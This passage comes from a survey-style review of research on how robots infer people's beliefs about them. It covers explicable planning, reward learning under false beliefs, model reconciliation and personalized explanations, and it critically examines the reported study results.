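People also reveal what they expect when they tell a robot what to do. One way to instruct a robot is to give it a reward function, which assigns numbers to its situations and actions. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the reward function as a clue to the behavior the person wants, because she chooses rewards that would produce that behavior if the robot worked the way she thinks it does.

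In one example, a robot can press one of two switches, after which it can do nothing more. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes each leads to the other's end state. She can only reward pressing a switch, so she rewards the wrong one, and a robot that maximizes her reward ends up in the unsafe state. No reward function can both lead the robot to the safe state and look correct to her. But the expectation behind her reward, that the robot should end up safe, makes sense in both her model and the robot's.

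The algorithm works out which states the supervisor might want the robot to visit or avoid. It assumes that the robot knows her beliefs about how its actions work and that she expects it to act optimally. If some optimal course of action in her model passes through a state, she can't have wanted the robot to avoid it. If she wanted the robot to visit a state, every optimal course of action in her model must pass through it. This gives two lists:

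- possible forbidden states, which no optimal course of action visits;
- possible goal states, which every optimal course of action visits.

The lists of states to avoid and states to visit are both too long, because they include states that the person has no opinion about. The robot looks for behavior that respects both lists in its own model. If there is none, it asks her whether it really needs to avoid or visit a particular state, and tries again with the shorter lists.

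In grid-world tests with simulated answers, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the environment and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an existing method, took the lists at face value, asked nothing, and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan say their algorithm never violates an expectation, but this guarantee requires truthful answers and a correct model of the supervisor's beliefs.

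This method needs a human mental model as input, and Mechergui and Sreedharan leave obtaining one to other work. If the robot wrongly thought that the supervisor knew which switch was which, it would conclude that she wanted the unsafe state and would go there without asking.

### What people can say, and how much they will answer

A person can't list all her beliefs about a robot, and she may not know where they differ from the robot's. The work on assistive robotics makes both points, and notes that users may not realize that an object or action is unknown to the robot. Someone who has never thought about Fetch's torso has no belief about it to report. If Fetch asks whether moving requires a lowered torso, she may make up an answer, or take the question as a hint that it does. An open task, such as getting from room A to room B, is less suggestive. But about half of the questions that Grover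 and colleagues' algorithm generated asked the person to check a plan, which could make her suspect that something is wrong with it.

Another obstacle is that the person and the robot may not share a vocabulary. Ho and Tran assume that they do. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) makes the same assumption in a system that updates the probabilities of candidate human models after each argument. The problem also affects foils, because a planner can't test "go straight there" until someone has translated it into named actions. A user of the assistive robot may ask about a "greenish cup" that the robot's software lists as a green mug, and the robot relies on a language model to match the two.

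Nobody knows how many such questions people would put up with. The experiments on foils, direct questions, dialogue and rewards all ran on benchmark problems with software in place of people, so they could not measure this. Grover and colleagues ask for simple answers to avoid overwhelming people, but their method still needs almost one question per uncertain fact. A realistic robot model could have hundreds of features, and the questioning would have to start over with each new user.

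## Learning the model from judgments and behavior

A robot can also learn about people's beliefs without questioning them. Observers can mark which of its steps make sense to them. People also steer robots and walk around them in ways that depend partly on what they believe. From such data, an algorithm can learn

- a score for how expected a plan looks;
- a predictor of what the person expects the robot to do next;
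- a model of the beliefs themselves, such as what the person thinks an action does.

### Scoring plans from people's labels

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that people make sense of a robot's actions by linking them to tasks. In one example, a rover has to put a resource into storage and observe two locations. A labeler goes through the plan step by step and labels each action with the task it seems to serve (collecting, storing or observing). When the rover drives into a cell and straight back out, she can't see what the return is for and leaves it unlabeled. The plan's score is the share of its actions that have a label. Fetch's four-step plan would score 3/4 if the observer understood every action except tucking.

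The labeler also notes which task she expects next, and these expectations provide data for a predictor. For example, after the rover picks up its resource, she expects it to head for storage, but it goes to make an observation instead.

Zhang and colleagues use these labels to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once, so the label of one step can depend on its neighbors. Its inputs are each action and the facts that hold after it. The planner can use the predicted labels to choose among finished plans or to guide its search for a new one. In simulated rover problems, searching for predictable plans made the plans up to 12% longer.

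In a test with people, a robot built towers from blocks that looked identical, although some were heavy and had a higher planning cost to lift. To avoid lifting a heavy block, the robot sometimes made extra moves that looked pointless to anyone who couldn't tell the blocks apart. The researchers trained the model on labeled plans for 23 problems, which they expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then labeled videos of eight new problems. They could make sense of 97.3% of the steps when the planner used the learned model and 77.8% when it only minimized cost. On average, they rated the plans 9.65 out of 10 with the learned model and 6.92 without it. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary problems, because Zhang and colleagues tested only problems where the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd.

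Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, learn something narrower. They already have a human model, which they use to generate the plans a person expects, and they learn how far the robot can depart from those plans before people object. They measure the departure in three ways. One compares the sets of actions in the robot's plan $\pi$ and the expected plan $\pi'$:

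$$\delta_A(\pi, \pi') = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi')|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi')|}$$

Fetch's plan and the observer's expected plan share three of four actions, so the distance is 1/4. This measure ignores order, so it can't distinguish a car that signals before changing lanes from one that signals afterward. Another measure compares the situations that the two plans pass through, so it captures whether the turn signal was on during the lane change. The third compares causal links, in which one action produces a fact that the next action needs.

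Twenty licensed drivers judged each action of a simulated self-driving car, which gave the researchers 159 scored plans. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the scores from the three distances. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 54% for a linear model. For a Fetch robot delivering drinks and parcels, the figures were 75% and 31%. These figures describe the fit after training and may overstate accuracy on new plans. But on all 13 new driving problems, ten people gave the planner's choice a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan. In seven of these problems, the planner's choice had a higher cost.

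The human models came from sources covered earlier. For the car, the drivers answered eight questions, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes. A modeler wrote the majority view into the action definitions and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided. For Fetch, an expert guessed that people would think it risky to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. Fitting the regression provides a rough check on such guesses, because if the assumed expectations were badly wrong, distances from them should predict people's judgments poorly.

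### What a score cannot tell the robot

A score is enough for choosing a plan that people will find unsurprising, but it doesn't identify which belief made a step look odd. Suppose two observers both leave the step where Fetch tucks its arm unlabeled. One doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, and the other knows this but thinks the arm is already tucked. They need to hear different facts, but their labels are the same, so a model trained on those labels makes the same predictions for both. The model also can't predict how either observer would label the plan after an explanation, unless its training data includes labels people gave after hearing explanations.

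A predictor offers a little more, because it can help Fetch identify which alternative to rule out. If Fetch can predict that the observer expects it to drive as soon as it has the block, it can respond much as if she had asked why it didn't drive then. But like the lists of expected next actions described earlier, a predictor doesn't capture her reasons.

One practical advantage of labels over a full model is that people can label a plan without sharing the robot's vocabulary for preconditions and effects. Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about how people mentally represent the robot.

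### Inferring beliefs from how people steer

Someone who steers a machine badly may be choosing actions that would work if the machine responded as she expects. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this possibility to infer what people believe about a system's dynamics, the rules for how actions change the situation. In a planning model, the dynamics are the preconditions and effects of actions.

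Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that in situation $s$ a person chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

This is the noisily rational person from earlier, now choosing single actions and not whole plans. $Q(s,a)$ is how good she thinks the action is, counting what comes after it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

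$R$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $V(s')$ is the value she places on the next situation. The unknown is $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability she assigns to ending up in $s'$. The machine may behave differently from what she believes.

The algorithm looks for the $T$ that makes her recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_{T} \sum_{i} \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

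Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains her actions in task $i$. Each task has its own rewards and its own $Q$, but all tasks share the same believed dynamics. In practice, the algorithm adjusts $Q$ and $T$ together and adds a penalty when they violate the equation that connects them.

Suppose an operator steering Fetch by remote control has to bring the block to location 2. If she keeps ordering it to move while its arm is out, her commands are likely under a $T$ in which such a move works and unlikely under one in which it fails. The algorithm would therefore favor the hypothesis that she believes Fetch can move without tucking its arm.

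A single task is rarely enough to infer the operator's beliefs. If she only drives to one target, her actions fit the absurd belief that every action leads straight to that target. Adding tasks with other targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $T$ to outcomes that some action can actually produce. This helped when the operator's beliefs were wrong in a systematic way, but did not reliably help when the errors varied from place to place.

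In simulations, the algorithm recovered false beliefs that the researchers had built into simulated users. One user thought the arrow keys set an object's velocity, but they set its acceleration, and the object kept drifting. The algorithm inferred that she expected no inertia and expected to control velocity. It had 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 tasks, far more than anyone would give a household robot.

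For people, the researchers used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve participants made five unassisted attempts at each of nine landing sites. Their actions made the most sense in a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. To assist the players, the software worked out what each key press would have done in the slower game and carried out the action that came closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

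The results are good evidence that the inferred dynamics are useful for assistance, but weaker evidence about what the players believed, because nobody had an independent record of their beliefs. Someone who understood the game's physics perfectly but reacted too slowly would also play as though the game were slower, and slowing it down would help her too. Reddy and colleagues similarly note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too demanding. Whether a player holds a false belief may not matter for assistance, but it matters for explanation, since a player with slow reactions gains nothing from hearing how strong gravity is.

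The method also requires knowing the person's rewards and the real dynamics, and it assumes that her beliefs don't change while she plays. In the continuous tasks, the models of believed dynamics had at most seven parameters, far fewer than a realistic planning model would need. The method learns from people's actions, so it can't use an observer who only watches Fetch tuck its arm.

### When different beliefs explain the same behavior

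The algorithm needs to know the rewards because people's behavior depends on their beliefs and preferences together. Suppose an operator always tucks Fetch's arm before driving. At least two combinations of belief and preference would explain this:

| What she believes about moving | What she prefers | Her plan |
|---|---|---|
| It requires a tucked arm | Has no opinion about the arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |
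| It doesn't require a tucked arm | Dislikes driving with the arm out | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |

If driving with the arm out bothers her as much as two extra actions would, her plan in the second row has a cost of 5 without the tuck and 4 with it. She tucks in both cases, so the data can't show which explanation is true, which statisticians call an identification problem.

More observations of the same kind don't help. Let $\xi$ be the recorded behavior, and let $(b_1, r_1)$ and $(b_2, r_2)$ be the two combinations of beliefs and rewards. By Bayes' rule,

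$$\frac{P(b_1, r_1 \mid \xi)}{P(b_2, r_2 \mid \xi)} = \frac{P(\xi \mid b_1, r_1)}{P(\xi \mid b_2, r_2)} \cdot \frac{P(b_1, r_1)}{P(b_2, r_2)}$$

If both combinations predict the behavior equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the robot keeps its initial assumptions. A noisily rational operator who merely dislikes driving with the arm out would sometimes skip the tuck, but if she disliked it strongly enough, she would skip it too rarely for the robot to count on seeing it.

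A different situation can show whether an operator believes Fetch must tuck its arm before moving or merely dislikes how the untucked arm looks. If the arm jams and can't be tucked, the first operator will leave Fetch where it is, while the second may drive it anyway. If Fetch refused to move, only the second operator would be surprised, so the two would also need different explanations.

An algorithm can keep track of such alternatives instead of choosing one too early. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* describes a 2024 method that gives a weight to every combination of an agent's goal and the starting situation. After each action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action given that combination. Combinations that predict the same actions keep the same relative weights, so the ambiguity remains visible, though the method can't remove it.

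Learning both unknowns at once is hard in practice too. In a grid-world simulation, Reddy and colleagues compared their algorithm with a variant of an existing method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. The variant did better than chance but much worse than their algorithm, which learns the believed dynamics from tasks with known rewards and then uses them to infer rewards in new tasks.

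### How reward learning can get preferences backward

Many systems use people's ratings of robot behavior to learn what they want, and assume that the raters know what the robot can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It cleans every room except the living room, which has one, and its owner gives it a low rating because she doesn't know about this limitation. An algorithm that assumes she does know will misread the rating as an expression of her preferences.

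In their model, the owner works out how she would expect the robot to act, given her preferences and her beliefs about its dynamics, and then compares its behavior with that expectation. For a sequence of $n$ actions, the predicted rating is

$$\tilde{\gamma} = \gamma_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)$ is how probable she considered each action. Suppose the observer gives tucking a probability of 0.1 and each of Fetch's other three actions 0.9. On a ten-point scale, the predicted rating is 5.2, whereas it would be 9 if tucking had seemed as natural as the rest.

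The same formula shows how a learned preference can be reversed. Gong and Zhang simulate a person who believes that a robot's "up" and "down" actions are swapped. If she wants the robot to reach a corner at the top of a grid, she expects it to choose "down", so the model predicts that she will give "up" a low rating, even though it moves the robot toward that corner. An algorithm that assumes she understands the actions would infer that she wants the robot at the bottom.

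Gong and Zhang's algorithm infers the preferences and the believed dynamics together from the ratings. They report that it recovered people's preferences in simulation and in a user study in which the robot's appearance gave people false beliefs about it. Methods that assumed correct beliefs could infer the opposite preferences. The identification problem remains, because when two combinations of preferences and believed dynamics predict the same ratings, the result depends on the algorithm's prior assumptions. The rating model also keeps the person's beliefs fixed, although someone who repeatedly saw the robot choose "up" and move up would probably notice her mistake.

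Not every false belief does this much damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred rewards depended less on how wrong their beliefs were than on how much the beliefs changed their behavior. A false belief about Fetch's torso that never affects what an operator does would therefore barely distort what a robot learns about her preferences, whereas swapping two directions affects nearly every move.

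Robots can also shape the data they learn from. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names certain features of a task before a person demonstrates it. This justifies the learning algorithm's assumption that the person paid attention to those features. In a study with 12 participants, this was the only one of three conditions in which the demonstrations improved the learned reward on average. But naming features addresses only attention, and someone can attend closely to Fetch's arm and still be wrong about what driving requires.

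### Inferring beliefs during a shared task

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, reverses the assumption that Reddy and colleagues make. The robot assumes that its partner knows how actions work and plans sensibly, so it attributes her mistakes to not knowing part of the reward function. In one example, reaching one corner of a grid earns 10 points and reaching another earns 100. A partner who heads for the 10-point corner presumably doesn't know about the 100 points.

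The system proceeds in four steps:

1. It lists the possible states of the partner's knowledge. With $n$ parts to the reward function there are up to $2^n$, because she may or may not know each part.
2. It computes how someone with each state of knowledge would act and compares this with what the partner has done.
3. It weighs the benefit of correcting her against the cost of interrupting the task.
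4. If it decides to speak, it simulates how she would continue with each missing part added in turn, and tells her the one that would raise the total reward most.

The last step resembles the search for a minimal explanation, but it evaluates only one fact at a time. If a partner needed two facts before either made a difference, the system would assign no benefit to telling her either one.

Tabrez and colleagues tested the system on a color version of Sudoku, which participants solved together with a robot arm. When a participant picked a color that would lead to failure, the robot interrupted before she placed it. For some participants it only warned of the failure, and for others it also gave the reason. This comparison can show whether people value the reason, but not whether the robot had correctly identified a gap in their knowledge. A participant who knew the rule but had miscounted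 would trigger the same interruption, because the system has no way to represent a slip.

Later work reduces computing time and models the learner's skill. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) reports an algorithm for choosing what a coach should say that runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and handles much larger tasks. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how skilled a learner is instead of which facts she lacks. In a drone-racing study with 33 participants, its coach improved learning more than existing systems did. Estimating skill suits tasks where people know what to do but can't yet do it, though Fetch couldn't use the estimate to choose which fact to explain.

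These coaching systems estimate what a person knows about a task or how well she performs it. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, try to infer what she believes about the robot itself. They start from the observation that people may give a robot arm a wide berth if they think it could swing toward them, and pass close by if they think it will stay over its box. Each candidate mental model $m$ predicts what the robot will do next, and the person chooses her steps accordingly. Starting from equal probabilities, the method updates each candidate with every step $a_t$ she takes in situation $s_t$:

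$$P(m \mid \xi) \propto P(m) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, m)$$

In an online study, 102 people moved a character across a grid, past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. Participants read which of these the robot would do, practiced with it, and had to predict its next move correctly before they could start. Brooks and Szafir therefore had a known mental model to compare with the one their method inferred. They used ten people's data to tune the reward function and tested the method on the other 92.

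The method picked the right mental model 45.2% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the right one was among its top two guesses 78.5% of the time. Participants' movements therefore contained information about their beliefs, even in an encounter of a few steps. But the test conditions were favorable, because the method chose from only four candidates, one of which was always correct, and knew the participant's goal. When it had to infer the goal as well, it inferred the goal no better than a simpler method that treated the robot as a fixed obstacle.

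When the method was wrong, it usually confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed goal, or the random robot with the one that gave chase. Participants could safely walk close to either of the first two and had reason to keep away from the others, so different beliefs led to similar paths. A robot deciding how much room to give a passer-by may only need to infer whether she thinks it is safe to come close. To explain why it has started moving, it also needs to infer whether she thought it was parked or on its way somewhere, and her path gives little evidence of that.

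## Learning which explanations work without learning the model

A robot can sometimes explain itself well without knowing what a person believes, if it can predict which facts will make its behavior look sensible to her. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a classifier to make this prediction. People receive some facts about a robot, watch it act, and label each step as expected or unexpected. The classifier learns how the facts change the labels, and nobody has to write down or infer the beliefs behind them.

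### Labels that depend on what people have heard

The robot in this work plans with a Markov decision process, a planning model in which actions can have random outcomes and earn rewards. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. A step $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$ consists of a situation, the action taken in it, and the situation that follows.

The designer gives the robot a list $\Psi$ of explanatory messages, each with a cost. A message is a plain statement about the robot model, such as "the robot slips with probability 0.25 on gray cells". The labeling model is a function

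$$\mathcal{L}(\langle s, a, s' \rangle, m) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $m$ is the set of messages the person has received and 1 means that she finds the step expected. In theory, a step is expected if an optimal policy in her updated model could produce it. The classifier never sees that model. It learns only from steps, messages and labels.

With Fetch, the three facts from the earlier table would give three messages and eight possible sets of them. Observers' labels could show that the fact about the arm makes tucking look expected, and that adding only the lowered-torso requirement makes driving look impossible. Unlike a plan score, the labeling model would then show the robot which explanation backfires, though not why.

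The training data is also easier to collect. To learn a general score for plans, researchers need a balanced sample of sensible and odd plans, and Sreedharan and colleagues know of no obvious way to draw one from all possible plans. They instead show people only what the robot would do and vary the messages. The drawback is that this data doesn't cover steps the robot would not take, so the robot can't use the classifier to look for a different plan that needs no explanation.

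The method explains behavior that the person has just watched. Explaining a whole policy would be harder, because the robot might have to justify its choices in situations that never arise, and few people could read a full policy unless the task were tiny.

### A detour in the warehouse

In the main example, a warehouse robot carries boxes from racks to a dispatch chute. It recharges at a docking station, station 1, and must also take fragile boxes there for inspection. A new employee sees the robot detour to the station and doesn't know why.

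Telling a person everything about the robot could overwhelm her. She could instead ask about the step that seems odd, but facts about that step may not help. For example, if she thinks the robot's battery is full, telling her that the station recharges it won't explain why the robot went there.

The robot instead chooses the set of messages that minimizes

$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_{i} \left(1 - \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\langle s_i, a_i, s_{i+1} \rangle, m)\right)$$

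where $C(m)$ is the cost of the messages, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the learned labeling model, and the sum counts the steps it predicts the person will find unexpected. The weight $\alpha$ sets how many units of message cost the robot should accept to avoid one unexpected step.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. The detour has three steps the employee does not expect, each message costs 1, and $\alpha$ is 2.

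| Messages | Message cost | Predicted unexpected steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| "The box is fragile" | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| "Fragile boxes are inspected at station 1" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot should state the inspection rule and leave out the fact about the box. Stating only that the box is fragile is worse than silence, because it adds a message and doesn't explain the detour. If $\alpha$ were below 1/3, silence would have the lowest total, since three unexpected steps would then count for less than one message.

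In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a strict requirement that the robot's messages make every step expected. The robot looks for the set of messages that meets this requirement with the least communication effort. This gives the same answer in the table, but no answer if some step stays unexpected whatever the robot says. The weighted sum would still return the best compromise.

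Checking a set of messages takes only a prediction for each step, whereas the search described earlier solves a planning problem for each candidate model. But the number of possible sets still doubles with every message added to the list.

### Simulated observers

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested whether a classifier could learn such labels from simulated people. They ran 20 tests in each of three small grid worlds: Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers passengers; Four Rooms, where the robot moves between rooms to reach a goal; and the warehouse.

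For each test, they

1. copied the robot model and changed three randomly chosen parameters, such as the position of a box or the cost of a step, to create a simulated person;
2. generated robot behavior from random starting points;
3. gave the simulated person a random set of messages, each of which corrected one parameter;
4. labeled a step unexpected if the action was not optimal in the corrected model, or if the outcome was impossible in it.

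The classifier was a decision tree, which predicts a label by applying a series of simple tests to its input. Each tree in Four Rooms and the warehouse had 900 training examples and 100 test examples. In Taxi, where labeling took more computation, each had about 220 training examples and 28 test examples. Sreedharan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of training data and concluded that even a simple tree could easily capture the effect of the messages.

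The simulated people made the tree easier to learn in ways that real people might not. They planned optimally, accepted every message, and changed exactly the belief it addressed. Each test also had only one simulated person, so the tree never had to fit labels from different people.

### Thirty-eight people and a fragile box

To find out whether real people's reactions were consistent enough to learn from, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read four facts about the warehouse robot: it can't pass through racks, it goes to station 1 when its battery is low, a green sign means the battery is full, and it should take the shortest route to its goal. They then took a short test on them.

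Each participant watched eight runs in which the robot, with a full battery, took a fragile box to station 1 before delivering it. They saw the first run without any explanation. Before each of the others, they received one of seven messages, in random order.

The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first run and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38. The tree scored 0.935 in ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing.

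The tree's score of 0.935 means little without the share of the most common label, which the preprint doesn't give. The version published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) adds that about 7% of the labels were "unexpected" in one random test set, a tenth of the data. On that set, a program that ignored both the steps and the messages and always answered "expected" would be right about 93% of the time, almost the same as the tree's score.

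The IJCAI version also reports a precision of 0.9637 and a recall of 0.9568 on that test set. Precision is the share of the tree's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of steps with that label that it finds. The paper doesn't say which label the figures describe. If they described the "unexpected" label, the tree would have been right on more than 99% of the test set, which is hard to square with a cross-validation score of 0.935. They more likely describe the "expected" label. In that case, out of 1,000 steps,

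- 930 would be expected, and the tree would label about 890 of them correctly;
- 70 would be unexpected, and the tree would catch about 36 of them;
- the tree would be right about 926 times in total, slightly less often than a program that always answered "expected".

On this reading, the tree did learn something, because it found about half of the unexpected steps, while the constant answer would miss them all. But it missed the rest, and unexpected steps are the ones a robot most needs to predict. When the tree wrongly predicts that people will expect a step, the robot has no reason to explain it.

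Cross-validation may also have made the task easier than predicting a new person's reactions. The researchers don't say whether they kept each participant's labels in the same fold. If they didn't, the tree could have been trained on some of a person's labels and tested on the rest.

The design makes it hard to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of repetition. Only the first run had no message, and by the sixth run, a participant might have accepted the detour because she had already seen it five times. The random order allows a fair comparison among the messages, but not between a message and no message.

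Discarding the seven participants adds to this problem. Sreedharan and colleagues expect fewer such cases among experts or people with a stake in the robot's success, which suggests that they blame inattention for the answers. Some of the seven may have been careless, but others may have guessed that the robot had a good reason to stop at the station. For them, giving no explanation would have been best, and the training data no longer includes anyone like them.

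Seven messages can form 128 sets, but each participant went through only eight, ranging from no messages to all seven. Thirty-five of the sets contain three messages, so on average only about one participant saw the robot after receiving any given set of three. For most sets, the tree has to generalize from others.

The study tested how well labels could be predicted but did not test explanations. A natural next test would be to have the robot choose messages for new participants and check whether those participants then find its behavior expected.

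### Why one message can do the work of two

The tree predicted that people would not expect the visit to station 1 without an explanation, but would expect it once they knew that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection there. It also predicted that knowing the inspection rule alone would be enough.

This explanation is shorter than the minimally complete one, which needs both facts. In the formal theory, a message changes only the belief it mentions, so someone who thinks the box is ordinary and learns the rule for fragile boxes still has no reason to expect a visit to the station. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people fill in the missing fact. If the robot mentions a rule about fragile boxes and then drives to the place where the rule applies, they can deduce that it is carrying one.

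A learned model can pick up such inferences because its labels come from people who make them. A planner with a perfect record of the employee's beliefs would still tell her a fact she doesn't need if it assumed she takes every message literally.

The evidence for this inference is indirect. With the messages in random order, about half of the 38 participants should have learned the rule before learning that the box was fragile. The paper reports the tree's predictions but not how these participants labeled the detour. A tree can also leave out a message because there are too few examples to show the message's effect.

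The tree also departed from the formal theory on slips. It predicted that people would accept a slip even if nobody had told them the robot could slip, whereas under the rule used for the simulated people, someone who thinks slipping is impossible should find every slip unexpected. In the few cases where participants saw a slip before learning that the robot could slip, most accepted it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this is because a slip only tilted the picture of the robot and didn't take the robot off its route. They leave open whether people would react the same way to more common or more harmful slips.

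### Whether the order of messages matters

The IJCAI version lists four assumptions. The first two are also in the preprint:

- the order of the messages doesn't matter;
- the people who supply the labels have similar mental models, and the person receiving the explanation shares them;
- the robot represents the task in at least as much detail as the person does;
- the robot and the person share some vocabulary for the task.

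Sreedharan and colleagues think it is easy to meet the assumption that the order of messages doesn't matter, because the messages are facts about a model. In theory, adding the same facts in a different order produces the same model, but people have to make sense of each fact as it arrives.

Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, tested this with an imaginary escape from a damaged nuclear plant. Some participants played a helper outside who could report one dangerous location at a time. The researchers learned from their choices which orders people prefer. These preferences depended heavily on how much each new fact would change the listener's plan. Other participants then played the person inside, who received the warnings one by one and had four minutes to find a safe route.

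| Order of the warnings | Found the correct route | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from helpers | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 58.4 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and lower is better. Zakershahrak and colleagues report that people given the learned order had a significantly lower workload than the others. The evidence that it led to better routes is weaker. The difference between one failure in 27 and seven in 48 could easily be chance, and only 12 people received the warnings by distance. The researchers also used 87 of 163 responses, after excluding people who failed a check question or ran out of time. If a confusing order made people slower, excluding those who ran out of time would hide some of its effect.

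In an earlier task by the same group, about guiding someone out of a building after an earthquake, the learned preferences matched 23 of 27 explanations that people gave in new scenarios. Helpers therefore seem to agree on a good order. For the labeling model, though, order matters only if it changes the listener's final judgment. It may matter less in the warehouse, because someone watching a robot deliver a box has less to work out than someone planning an escape under time pressure. Adding order to the classifier's input would also greatly increase the number of possible inputs, since seven messages can come in 5,040 orders.

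### Expectations that depend on earlier steps

The classifier also judges each step separately, using the robot's description of the current situation. This works if the person's expectations depend only on what that description includes. But suppose an employee thinks the robot should visit two places before it delivers a box. Whether she expects it to head for the chute depends on where it has already been, and the robot's description may not include that.

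Sreedharan and colleagues simulated this case with a conditional random field, the type of sequence model that earlier work used to score plans, and it predicted 80% of the labels correctly. The test appears only in the IJCAI version, which doesn't give the share of the most common label in this case, so it is unclear how much better the model did than always guessing that label would. Still, the result suggests that a robot may be able to handle expectations based on a more detailed view of the task than its own, at some loss of accuracy.

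### Learning a separate model for each type of person

The study gave all participants the same briefing, so it could not show what happens when people start with different beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues propose sorting people into groups and learning a labeling model for each. A robot meeting someone new would infer their group from their reactions. They suggest treating this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for planning when something is hidden, in this case the person's group.

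Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, built such a system. It first trains a labeling model for each person in the training data and uses it to find the smallest set of messages that would make everything that person was shown look expected. It then clusters people who need similar messages. To choose the number of clusters, the algorithm counts how often two people in the same cluster label the same step differently after the same messages. It stops adding clusters when another one would barely reduce that count. Finally, it trains one labeling model on each cluster's pooled data.

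With a new person, the robot starts with a probability for each type and updates it with the labels she gives, much as Brooks and Szafir's method does with the steps a person takes. Suppose two types are equally likely, and without an explanation the detour looks unexpected to 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. If the new person marks it as unexpected, the probability that she belongs to the first type rises from 50% to 90%. The robot may therefore hold back an explanation to see how she reacts. This briefly confuses her, but it may spare her irrelevant explanations later.

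The update treats every label as independent evidence. At each stage, the person labels all the steps so far, and the interface in Soni and colleagues' user study kept her earlier labels unless she changed them, so the robot could count one judgment several times and become too sure of her type.

Soni and colleagues tested the system on simulated people in Four Rooms and in a rescue task with five types of supervisor. Each type was wrong about two different things. For example, one saw no point in refueling and thought driving through a puddle could break the robot. The researchers compared the total penalty for messages and unexpected steps with that of a system that knew each person's type from the start. With messages and unexpected steps weighted equally, the fastest of their better-performing planners had a penalty 0.93 higher than that system's in the rescue task and 0.62 higher in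 Four Rooms. For a single labeling model trained on everyone, the penalty was 12.06 and 7.40 higher.

The single model probably failed because the types labeled the same steps differently and it learned the majority label. If only one type in five is puzzled by refueling, most labels for that step are "expected", and a model that isn't given the person's type will learn not to explain it. A robot trained with the original method on a mixed group could therefore fail to address the confusions of every minority in it.

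The clustering found the right types in all but one setting, where it merged two types whose members had labeled everything they were shown as expected. The algorithm can only separate people whose differences affect the behavior they label.

Soni and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people, who each read a briefing that gave them the beliefs of one of the five types. Half received personalized messages, and the other half received messages meant to satisfy all five types.

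| Average result | Messages for all types | Personalized messages | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 120.5 | 100.9 | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

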